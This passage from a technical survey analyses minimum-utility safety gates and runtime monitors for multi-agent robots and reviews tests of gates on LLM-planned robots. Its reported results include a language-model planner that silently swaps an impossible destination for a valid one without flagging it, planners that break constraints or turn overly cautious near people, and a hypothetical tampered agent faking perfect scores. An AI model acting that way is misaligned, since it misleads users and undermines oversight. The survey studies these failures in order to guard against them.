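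Each check took about 106 milliseconds, including 90 to identify which projects, people or documents a text referred to. Mistakes at this stage caused most of the remaining violations. Wu and Gong also ran the scenarios with eight language models as the agents. The models committed 14 to 98 percent of the possible violations on their own, and 3 to 6 percent with Distributed Sentinel.

The safety proof assumes that some department has recorded every restriction in a form that the sidecars can check. Wu and Gong also assume that the agents are well-meaning, so their results do not show how the system would perform against an agent controlled by an attacker.

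### Feeding a verdict back to the gate

The coordinator can use a verdict before the next joint action by lowering a local utility. Let mᵢ be 0 if a monitor has reported a violation that involves agent i, and 1 otherwise. The gate then replaces each utility Uᵢ with

min(Uᵢ, mᵢ)

If A has left its approved path, its score of 0.90 becomes 0 and the gate blocks the next action. If up to t monitors may send false reports, the coordinator can wait for t + 1 matching reports before it sets mᵢ to 0.

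The coordinator cannot treat the verdict "not yet known" as a refusal, because a rule about what must never happen has this verdict as long as it has not been broken. But the verdict can also mean that a monitor is waiting for data about the previous action. The coordinator can distinguish the two cases by checking for open questions such as b₀, and hold the next action until the monitors have resolved them. With Bauer and Falcone's method, three monitors and steps of 20 milliseconds, the wait is at most 60 milliseconds, and the arms are at rest during it.

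Once an action has started, the coordinator has to withdraw permission, for example by telling the guardians on the motors to cut the power. An arm moving at 50 cm per second travels another centimetre for every 20 milliseconds of delay, in addition to its braking distance. The monitors therefore need a rule that is broken before any harm occurs. "A stays on its approved path" can be broken while there is still room to stop, but by the time "A and B are never in the centre together" is broken, they may already have collided. In case a stop message is lost, designers can make permission expire after a short time unless the coordinator renews it.

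For software agents, a monitor's verdict can directly control the next step. In Bollig's system, a failed check can block the merge or pass the decision to a person.

Designers also have to decide how the group starts again. A verdict of false is permanent, so a gate that uses it will refuse every later action. Someone has to find the cause, put the arms in a safe state and restart the monitors.

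## What does it cost to let every agent block the group?

A minimum-utility gate gives every agent a veto. This protects each agent, but it also lets one agent's mistake block the whole group. A tampered agent can block the group deliberately, but healthy agents also block it by accident, and this happens more often in larger groups.

### How often does the gate refuse a good action?

Suppose a joint action is acceptable to every agent, but each agent wrongly scores it below θ with probability q. If the mistakes are independent, all n agents score it correctly with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The gate therefore refuses this good action with probability

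1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.02, a group of three arms refuses about 6 percent of good actions, and a group of twenty refuses 33 percent. Each of the twenty arms would need an error rate of about 0.3 percent to bring the group's rate back to 6 percent.

Mistakes with a common cause overlap, so they lead to fewer refusals. If all twenty arms always make their mistakes together, the group refuses only 2 percent of good actions. If no two mistakes ever coincide, it refuses 40 percent. Hiltunen and Rho (2026), in *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments under Joint Normality and Exchangeability*, use a convenient model for the cases in between. They study false alarms in large sets of statistical tests, but the mathematics is the same. Each error has a shared part and a part of its own:

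Xᵢ = √ρ Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) Zᵢ

The Z terms are independent normal errors, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. With ρ = 0.5 and q = 0.02, a group of twenty arms blocks about 18 percent of good actions.

The coordinator can ask for new scores after a refusal. If the errors are fresh each time, a group of twenty independent arms refuses a good action twice in a row only 11 percent of the time. Retrying does not help if C's sensor always reads low, and it also gives bad actions more chances to pass. An action with a 1 percent chance of passing wrongly has a 63 percent chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. The coordinator should therefore average each arm's repeated scores instead of accepting the first set that passes.

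### Why does noise lower the minimum?

Each agent's estimate can be right on average while the lowest estimate is too low on average. For two scores,

min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2

If the true utilities are equal, random errors in the estimates a and b leave their expected mean unchanged but make them differ, which lowers the expected minimum. *WD3* (2020), a paper on reinforcement learning, proves that the minimum of two unbiased estimates with independent normal errors is too low on average.

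The effect grows slowly with the size of the group. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the average highest value among n normal draws, and the average lowest value is equally far below the mean. When all agents have the same true score, the lowest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too low with three agents, 1.54 with ten and 1.87 with twenty. If every arm's true utility is 0.70 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest estimate averages 0.66 for three arms, 0.62 for ten and 0.61 for twenty. With θ = 0.60, the group of twenty seems barely to clear the threshold, although every arm's true utility is two standard deviations above it.

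This bias and the wrongful refusals are the same problem, so a designer should not count them twice. An arm whose true utility is two standard deviations above θ gets an estimate below θ about 2 percent of the time, which is the q of the earlier example. The bias is greatest when the agents' true utilities are equal. If C's utility is 0.62 and the others are at 0.90, the minimum is nearly always C's estimate and has almost no bias.

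Correlation reduces the bias too. The shared error Z₀ moves all the scores together, so it raises the minimum as often as it lowers it. Only the separate errors contribute to the bias, which is therefore multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75 it halves, to 0.42 standard deviations for three agents and 0.77 for ten. *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows how to derive such results from the independent case. Shared errors are still dangerous because they can raise every score at once.

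Adding the bias back to the minimum would be a mistake. For ten arms the correction would be 0.077, so the gate would release an action that C had scored at 0.53. C's own estimate is unbiased, so C's true utility would probably be below 0.60. It is safer to reduce the noise by averaging four independent readings, which halves the standard deviation and puts a utility of 0.70 four standard deviations above θ. With twenty arms, the gate would then refuse about 0.06 percent of good actions. Arms at rest can wait for the extra readings, but moving agents would need a larger margin to allow for the delay.

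### How should a designer choose the threshold?

Raising θ causes more wrongful refusals and lowering it causes more wrongful dispatches, so the choice depends on what each mistake costs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard rule for a related decision, whether to release an AI model. Let p be the probability that the action is unsafe, and let L be the cost of a wrongful dispatch divided by the cost of a wrongful refusal. Going ahead is worthwhile when

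p/(1 − p) ≤ 1/L

If dropping a piece is 100 times as bad as refusing needlessly, the group should act only if p, the probability of a drop, is at most 1/101, or about 1 percent. Suppose that only C is near its limit, that its true limit is 0.60, and that the errors in its utility estimate have a standard deviation of 0.05. If all true utilities in that range are equally likely beforehand, C's estimate has to be at least 0.72. It would have to be at least 0.67 if a drop were 10 times as bad as a needless refusal, and 0.60 if the two were equally bad.

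Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, tested this kind of choice on a program that recognises human activities and acts only if its uncertainty is low enough. They chose the cut-off that minimised the total penalty for errors and waiting. This cut-off fell from 1.0, which accepts every prediction, to 0.236 when an error was penalised 20 times as heavily as waiting. On one dataset, acting on only the most confident tenth of predictions reduced the error rate from 36.5 to 19.9 percent. Switching to another measure of uncertainty changed accuracy by less than 0.5 percent. However, the cut-off is useful only if the uncertainty score separates likely errors from unlikely ones, which it did not do reliably on the same dataset until the program's accuracy reached about 58 percent.

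Changing a gate's threshold can only trade wrongful dispatches for wrongful refusals, or the reverse. *What Can Be Enforced?* applies a classic statistical result to gates. For a given rate of wrongful dispatches, no rule using the same information can push the rate of wrongful refusals below a certain minimum. Lowering both rates beyond that point requires better information, such as another sensor.

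Refusal rates also need to be compared across situations. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, the mobile-robot gate approved motion in 56.4 percent of decision cycles on a clear path and in none at the staircase. The difference shows that the gate responded to the danger, but it still withheld motion in 43.6 percent of cycles on the clear path.

Under the cost rule, a refusal that idles twenty arms is worse than one that idles three, so L is smaller and the rule allows a greater risk to C. The group's convenience can then outweigh one agent's safety, which the minimum is meant to prevent. A designer can avoid this by first fixing the highest acceptable risk for each agent, then using the cost rule only to make the threshold stricter.

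### When no proposal satisfies everyone

A group can deadlock even when every refusal is correct, as in the earlier example where no position on the table suits both A and C. The arms hold position after each refusal, so the next round starts from the same state and the same proposal gets the same scores. Only a different proposal, such as moving C's tray first, can break the deadlock.

Deadlock also affects robots that correct their movements continuously. According to *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022), such robots can stall before reaching their goals because the pull towards the goals exactly balances the push of the safety constraints. This happens at the edge of the safe set, where safety is about to fail. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) found that the difficulty of analysing deadlocks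 grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots. It also proved that its method for escaping deadlock works, and demonstrated the method in simulations of two and three robots and on real robots.

A common remedy for deadlock is to make one robot give way. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) replaces fixed priorities with a table of preferences for how the robots yield to one another. It derives conditions on this table and on the robots' ordinary controller that rule out deadlock. The paper's controller may relax a safety constraint by a limited amount, which a wider safety margin offsets. In a minimum-utility gate, such preferences can decide which proposal to try next, but they must not override a score below the threshold.

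### Why the fallback needs its own safety argument

The fallback is also a joint action, but the gate never scores it. A gate could therefore reject a proposal whose lowest agent utility is 0.55 and leave the agents with a fallback that would score 0.30. The designers have to show separately that the fallback is safe in every state where the gate might reject a proposal.

Winged aircraft cannot stop in mid-air after a refusal, and even circling is not always safe. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) models air taxis with a minimum speed of 30 metres per second and a maximum turn rate of 0.1 radians per second. At their normal speed of 57 metres per second, the tightest circle has a radius of 57/0.1 = 570 metres. For two aircraft circling independently to stay 1,500 feet (457 metres) apart, the centres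 of their circles must be at least 570 + 570 + 457 = 1,597 metres apart. The simulated flight corridors are only 1,500 feet apart, so aircraft in neighbouring corridors could not all start circling safely unless they coordinated their turns.

In the simulation by Gaus and colleagues, a robot that drove on when unsure had many more collisions and much higher costs than one that waited. Their formula for choosing the cut-off assumes waiting has a fixed cost, so it leaves out accidents that happen while the robot waits.

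A good fallback can also end a deadlock. In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), robots always keep a recovery plan that returns them to a network of known positions. If a goal misses its deadline, the fallback completes the oldest goal by shifting robots into vacant positions. The paper proves that robots never overlap, however long their movements take, and that they eventually reach every goal that nobody withdraws or replaces.

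### Keeping robots out of conflicts

When aircraft cannot stop, conflicting constraints can lead to a collision instead of a standstill. Choi and colleagues simulate three air taxis in which every pair, considered alone, still has room to avoid a near-collision. With all three present, the turn one aircraft needs to avoid the second conflicts with the turn it needs to avoid the third, and they come too close. Engineers use the term "leaky corner" for a state that satisfies every pair's safety condition but is unsafe for the group.

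The method has three layers:

1. *A learned policy avoids crowds.* Choi and colleagues calculate a conflict range beyond which a neighbour poses little danger even if it behaves as badly as possible. During training, an aircraft receives a penalty when more than one other aircraft is within this range and approaching. One neighbour brings no penalty, because two aircraft can resolve a conflict between themselves.
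2. *A second program picks the most urgent pair.* For each neighbour, it calculates a safety score, and it selects the neighbour with the lowest.
3. *A safety filter corrects the pair's actions.* It makes the smallest change that keeps the two aircraft safely apart.

The filter is off for the first half of training so that the agents can learn their task. The required distance then rises gradually from zero.

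In a simulation of eight small drones, this method had no near-collisions, while two other methods had them in about 9 percent of the recorded moments. In a real test, three drones finished a course in 12.95 seconds. Drones that trained without the filter but flew with it took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from a crowded waypoint and that drone had to go round again.

The table shows the results for air taxis. In the first scenario, eight aircraft merged into one corridor, and in the second, sixteen flew through two crossing corridors. The near-collision rate is the percentage of recorded moments when two aircraft were too close.

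| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: near-collisions | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 987.4 s | 0.058% |
| Filter only | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 780.5 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and crowding penalty | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 660.8 s | 0.056% |

In both scenarios, training with the filter and the penalty cut travel time by a third compared with training with neither. It clearly reduced near-collisions only in the merging scenario, and did not eliminate them in either. The guarantee covers only pairs of aircraft, so conflicts among three or more can still occur, though the learned policy makes them rarer. A minimum-utility gate could use the same approach, with a planner that learns to avoid situations where the agents' requirements conflict.

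### Splitting the gate

The main way to reduce needless refusals is to let an agent block only the agents whose actions affect it. The designer draws an *interaction graph*, which links two agents when one agent's action can change the other's local utility. Agents that are connected, directly or through others, form a group with its own gate. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) describes a similar graph for agents that learn together and notes that the links may change with the state.

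Suppose twenty arms work in pairs at ten separate tables. With q = 0.02, each pair refuses a good action with probability

1 − 0.98² = 0.0396

or about 4 percent. The chance that at least one pair refuses is still 33 percent, but the other pairs can continue. On average, refusals stop 0.8 arms per round, compared with 6.6 under a single gate.

The split keeps the guarantee for every agent if nothing that happens in one group can change a utility in another. Each gate then checks everything that affects its own agents' scores, so a score of at least θ remains valid whatever the other groups do. The groups must also remain independent when one of them refuses. A single gate has two outcomes, the proposed joint action or the fallback. Ten gates, one for each pair, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combined outcomes because each pair may act or hold position, and no gate checks the whole combination.

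The graph must cover the entire action, not just its start. Two robots that can each travel 3 metres during an action need a link if they start closer together than 6 metres plus their minimum separation. Shared resources also create links. If one compressor supplies all ten tables, the grippers at one table can weaken those at another, so all twenty arms belong to one group. Engineers could remove these links by reserving a fixed share of the air for each table, but a busy table then couldn't use an idle table's share.

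Splitting does not help the three-arm cell, because all three arms share the centre. It also does little for twenty robots in a line if each affects the next, since they form a single connected group. The designer may be able to cut such a line in the middle if the two robots at the cut score at least θ whether both halves move, either half moves alone, or neither moves. The gate for each ten-robot half then refuses about 18 percent of good actions, compared with 33 percent for the whole line. The line cannot be cut between two robots if one has to leave a space as the other enters it. Split shields have the same limitation.

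Another option is to keep one central check but switch only a few agents to a backup policy. Brorholt and colleagues describe an earlier method that looks for a small set of agents whose switch is enough to keep everyone safe. The other agents carry on as before, but the central check becomes too slow for large groups.

### Searching for the best joint action

The coordinator could search for the joint action with the highest minimum utility across agents, instead of checking one proposal. If that minimum is below θ, no joint action is acceptable and the group really is deadlocked. Otherwise, the search finds an acceptable action that a planner might have missed.

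The search is difficult because there are so many joint actions. *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* (2021) finds exact answers by brute-force search in tests with up to 18 agents and three actions per agent, or as many as 387 million joint actions. Twenty arms with three actions each would have 3.5 billion. If the arms work in ten independent pairs, the coordinator can search each pair separately and check only 9 × 10 = 90 combinations.

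Connected agents can search by passing messages along the graph. The usual method, Max-Sum, looks for the highest total. *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (2022) points out that this method and its relatives apply only to values that add up, so they cannot find the highest minimum directly. On a graph without loops, however, the agents can replace each sum with a minimum, because

max over b of min(x, f(b)) = min(x, max over b of f(b))

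An agent at the end of a line can work out its best response to each of its neighbour's actions and send the neighbour only those results. Twenty agents in a line form 19 linked pairs. If each score depends on one pair, and each pair has nine possible combinations of actions, the group needs 19 × 9 = 171 scores.

In a single check, taking the minimum of noisy scores gives a result that is too low on average. A search also chooses the best of many candidates, which favours those whose errors happen to be high. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) uses these opposite effects to control bias in reinforcement learning, by taking the lowest of several estimates for each action and then choosing the action with the highest result. Upward errors are the dangerous ones for a gate, because a search through thousands of unsafe joint actions is likely to find one that passes by luck, just as repeated attempts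 would. The arms should therefore score the winning action again from fresh sensor readings, and the gate should use only the new scores.

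## What have tests of gates before dispatch found?

Researchers have tested several gates on robots, mostly in simulation. Most of these gates check a list of yes-or-no conditions instead of comparing the lowest utility with a threshold. This is a special case of taking the minimum, where each condition scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. These tests can show what happens when one failed condition blocks an action, but not how to choose θ or how noisy scores affect a gate.

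### Three simulated arms

Ramaswamy and Wang simulated an assembly cell with three UR5 arms, much like the three-arm cell, in 10,000 randomised episodes. They based the size of the faults on *Degradation Measurement of Robot Arm Position Accuracy*, a dataset from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It records how far a UR5's tool was from its intended position at different temperatures, loads and speeds.

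The paper's abstract reports that the system detected 99.6 percent of anomalies, compared with 2.1 percent for a single-agent baseline, and cut the detection delay by a factor of 3.5. The benefit of that cut depends on how long the delay was. For an arm moving at 50 cm per second, cutting the delay from 350 to 100 milliseconds saves 12.5 cm of travel, but cutting it from 35 to 10 saves only 1.25 cm. The abstract also lists zero collisions among the system's guarantees "under the stated assumptions", which is a mathematical result rather than a count of collisions in the simulation.

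A detection rate does not isolate the effect of a gate. A system can detect an anomaly after dispatch, when a gate can no longer block anything, and a program that raised an alarm in every episode would have a detection rate of 100 percent. The system also combines its gate with permission levels for each arm and a method for coordinating their meetings, so any of these could account for part of the difference. The abstract also does not specify whether "consensus gating" compares the lowest utility with a threshold. Measuring the gate's contribution would require running the same arms with the same faults, with and without the gate.

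### Telling a planner the rules and enforcing them

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, made this kind of comparison with a simulated drone and rover. The drone searches for a victim and the rover drives to the position it reports. A language model plans the mission, and a conventional program called the Robot Orchestrator releases one step at a time. Before each step, it checks that:

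1. the robot has the requested skill;
2. the details of the step are valid and match what the user asked for;
3. the step is the next one that the workflow allows;
4. the robot's current state permits it;
5. any value that the step needs from another robot has arrived and is valid.

This is a list of yes-or-no conditions and doesn't include a utility for each robot. The third and fifth checks do cover interactions between the robots, because they hold the rover back until the drone has found the victim.

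Liu and colleagues compared four versions of the system in 20 scenarios, eight of which contained a fault. A false dispatch is a step that reaches a robot even though it does not match a real skill or permitted place, or it is invalid in the current state. Brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Planner's information | Checks enforced | Steps matching real skills and places | False dispatches | Faults blocked |
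|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list of skills | No | 51% | 53% (39–67) | 0 of 8 |
| Skills and permitted area | No | 96% | 23% (14–37) | 0 of 8 |
| Skills and workflow rules | No | 96% | 23% (14–37) | 0 of 8 |
| Skills and workflow rules | Yes | 96% | 0% (0–8) | 8 of 8 |

Giving the planner a list of skills nearly doubled the share of steps that matched real skills and places. Adding the workflow rules to its instructions did not reduce false dispatches any further, but enforcing the rules did, with the planner's instructions unchanged.

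The eight faults were four unavailable robots, two destinations outside the permitted area and two failures of perception. When the planner had the rules but nothing enforced them, all eight invalid steps were dispatched and six made a robot move. One rover kept driving towards an invalid destination until the mission's 300-second limit. In the two cases where no robot moved, the rover's navigation program, a lower layer, rejected the destination.

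One of the perception faults shows why a check has to happen at dispatch. The drone finds the victim but transmits a corrupted coordinate, "not a number". The planner could not have checked this value because it did not exist when the planner wrote the plan. Without enforcement, the language model tends to estimate a position from the surrounding text and send the rover there. A format check would pass this estimate because it looks like an ordinary coordinate. With enforcement, the orchestrator reads the position directly from the drone's published data, finds no valid number, and refuses to send the rover.

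### How much do these numbers prove?

The upper limit of 8 percent for false dispatches reflects no errors in about 44 steps. Lowering it to 1 percent would take about 380 steps without an error. The interval for the faults is wide, from 68 to 100 percent, because there were only eight.

These intervals treat the steps and faults as random samples, but the orchestrator follows fixed rules and would block the same eight faults every time. The uncertainty is in how many of the faults that occur in practice violate one of its five checks. For example, none of the checks applies if a robot drops an object during an approved step. Liu and colleagues leave such failures to other parts of the system.

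The 0 percent result also follows partly from the definition of a false dispatch, which is a step that breaks the kind of condition the orchestrator checks. It confirms that the program works as intended. The 23 percent is more informative because it shows how often invalid steps got through when the planner had the rules but nothing enforced them.

The test does not show how well a team recovers from a refusal, because although the orchestrator allows the planner one new attempt, Liu and colleagues chose faults that no new plan could fix. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues describe an earlier gate that can approve a command, reject it or ask a person for missing information. They tested it on 230 commands, 30 simulated scenarios and a physical robot. It applies fixed rules to a command's hazards, so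 it too does not use a utility for each agent.

### The same plans with and without a gate

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 20 scenarios, using software stand-ins for a humanoid robot that loads objects and a four-legged robot that carries them. False dispatches fell from 94 percent with no skill list to 26 percent with the rules in the instructions, and to zero with enforcement.

A language model can write a different plan each time, so part of such a difference could be luck. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues generated one plan per scenario and ran each plan with and without enforcement. False dispatches fell from 9 of 35 steps without enforcement to none with it.

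Giving the planner more information also made some errors harder to spot. When a user asked for a red cube to go to an unknown location, a "rooftop helipad", the planner without a skill list invented a skill. With the skill list, it chose a real skill but kept the impossible destination. With the full rules, it replaced the helipad with a valid location called "dropoff" without flagging the change. That plan used only valid skills and locations, but it would have sent the cube to the wrong place. The orchestrator caught the substitution because its second check compares the plan with the user's request.

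In the three-arm cell, a planner could likewise replace an impossible action with a safe but useless one. All three arms might score it highly, because each arm's utility measures only whether the action is acceptable to that arm. The coordinator would need to check separately whether the action is what the user wanted.

Liu and colleagues also ran two trials on real robots, both with the request "bring me the red cube". When the user stood nearby, the humanoid handed over the cube. When the user was farther away, it loaded the cube onto the four-legged robot, which could not leave until loading was complete. The system can therefore run on real hardware, but two trials are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

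### Larger teams and poorer records

*Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* tested a gate on larger simulated teams. This gate also uses yes-or-no conditions. A proposal passes only if it meets all six, which cover task order, the robots' abilities, remaining energy, timing, shared resources, and limits on changes to protected work. The system then updates all its records together or not at all.

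In a factory with 12 robots and 72 tasks, the full system made no invalid commitments in five runs, while simulated versions of two earlier planning methods averaged 133 and 200 per run. All three finished every task, so counting finished tasks alone would have hidden this difference. The full system differed from the other two in more than its gate, so the gate may not explain the whole result.

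A second test, on a simulated construction site with 12 robots and about 200 tasks, removed one part of the system at a time. Over 30 runs, the full system again made no invalid commitments. Without the gate, it averaged 26.7 (standard deviation 51.4), so a few bad runs probably account for much of that average. A version that kept the gate but used a simpler record of the mission averaged 16.0. It still checked every proposal, but its record could omit a temporary restriction or contain an outdated reservation. A minimum-utility gate has the same weakness if the arms calculate their scores from a poor record of the state.

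Checking took much longer in larger missions, as the table shows. The last row comes from a single run.

| Robots | Tasks | Proposals checked per decision | Total checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76 | 1.9 | 1.05 s |
| 12 | 208 | 8.2 | 16.5 s |
| 20 | 330 | 29.9 | 150 s |
| 24 | 707 | 34.8 | 384 s |

In the largest mission, the system made 391 decisions, so checking took about one second per decision. Missions with more robots also had more tasks and more frequent disturbances, so the table does not show the effect of team size alone. Much of the growth in checking time came from checking more proposals for each decision. A gate that checks one proposal at a time would avoid that added time, but might need more rounds to find an acceptable action.

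The simulation did not include broken motors, sensor errors, poor radio links or the robots' detailed movements. The paper's proof also assumes that the records are never too optimistic. For example, a robot must always have at least as much energy as the records show. An agent that exaggerated its remaining energy would break this assumption.

### What a check before dispatch cannot catch

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared checks made before and during an action. Their gate applies yes-or-no rules about permissions, forbidden zones, force, speed and human approval. They simulated only one UR5e arm on a mobile base, so their test does not cover interactions between agents.

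In 1,000 trials, the gate blocked 490 of 507 unauthorised actions and none of the 493 authorised ones. Two other gates, which Qin and colleagues modelled on earlier systems, blocked the same share. A simpler set of fixed rules blocked about 60 percent, because it missed violations that depended on the situation. Qin and colleagues attribute the lack of needless refusals to the simulation's clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and they expect some needless refusals in real use.

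The systems differed in how they handled problems that Qin and colleagues introduced after an action had started, such as excessive force or a person coming too close. The two systems that checked only before the action detected none of these problems, and the robot always carried on unsafely. The full system, which also had a runtime monitor, detected 61.3 percent of them, and the robot carried on unsafely in 22.2 percent of cases. Without the monitor, the gate still blocked as many unauthorised actions, but the system detected no problems during execution.

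The 61.3 percent depends on detection probabilities that Qin and colleagues chose, so it does not measure how well real sensors would work. They set the monitor's chance of detecting a problem to between 30 and 90 percent, depending on the environment, with an average of 60 percent. Raising this setting from zero to 100 percent raised detection from zero to 96.4 percent. The monitor detected people coming too close in only 24.8 percent of cases because it checked for this only in environments meant to be shared with people.

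The checks before each action took less than a millionth of a second on average. On a real robot, Qin and colleagues expect each message between programs to take 100 to 500 millionths of a second, far longer than the checks.

### A gate with graded scores

The system in *LEASH* compares a numerical safety score with a threshold, but it controls only one robot arm. The test used six AI models as planners on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with a physical robot. Without the gates, the models caused or risked harm in 9 to 77 percent of runs, depending on the model and the setting. One dropped a phone into water, and another carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Neither movement caused a collision, so a score based only on clearance would not have stopped them.

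With the gates, the harm rate fell for all six models, and four of them had no harmful runs on the physical robot. The gates largely preserved the models' ability to complete tasks. These results support using graded scores for a single agent, although 13 physical tasks are too few to rule out rare failures. The results don't show how to combine scores from several agents.

*LEASH* runs its checks with a faster model that returns only a score or a choice, because a general-purpose model was too slow. The general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needed ten or more checks, which would add over three minutes. In the physical tests, some planners became overly cautious when people were present, although they had worked smoothly in similar simulated scenes. A simulation could therefore underestimate how often a real team would stand idle.

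### What the tests leave out

None of these results tests the prediction that needless refusals increase with group size. The construction tests included 20 robots, but they checked shared records rather than a separate noisy score from each robot. A direct test would give groups of 3, 10 and 20 agents the same acceptable proposals and count the refusals.

These tests also largely leave out lying agents. Liu and colleagues tested unavailable robots and corrupted data, and the NIST dataset describes unintentional errors in an arm's position. A tampered arm that always reports a perfect score is a different kind of fault. A test in the three-arm cell could make C report a perfect score every time, first with separate sensors for A and B and then with both relying on C's reported position. If the earlier analysis is right, the gate will protect A and B only in the first case.

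The reported results also do not directly compare the minimum with the mean. Lists of yes-or-no conditions cannot provide this comparison, because when every condition must hold, the mean of the zeros and ones is 1 exactly when the minimum is 1. The comparison needs graded scores and proposals on which the two rules disagree, such as the earlier one that C scored at 0.20.

Researchers could find these cases by recording all three scores for every proposal. If the rules disagreed on 5 percent of proposals, 10,000 episodes with one proposal each would provide 500 cases. Simulating those actions would show how many end in a collision or a dropped piece, and how many the minimum rule would have blocked needlessly. To compare whole missions, researchers would also have to run the team under each rule, because a refusal changes what the agents propose next.
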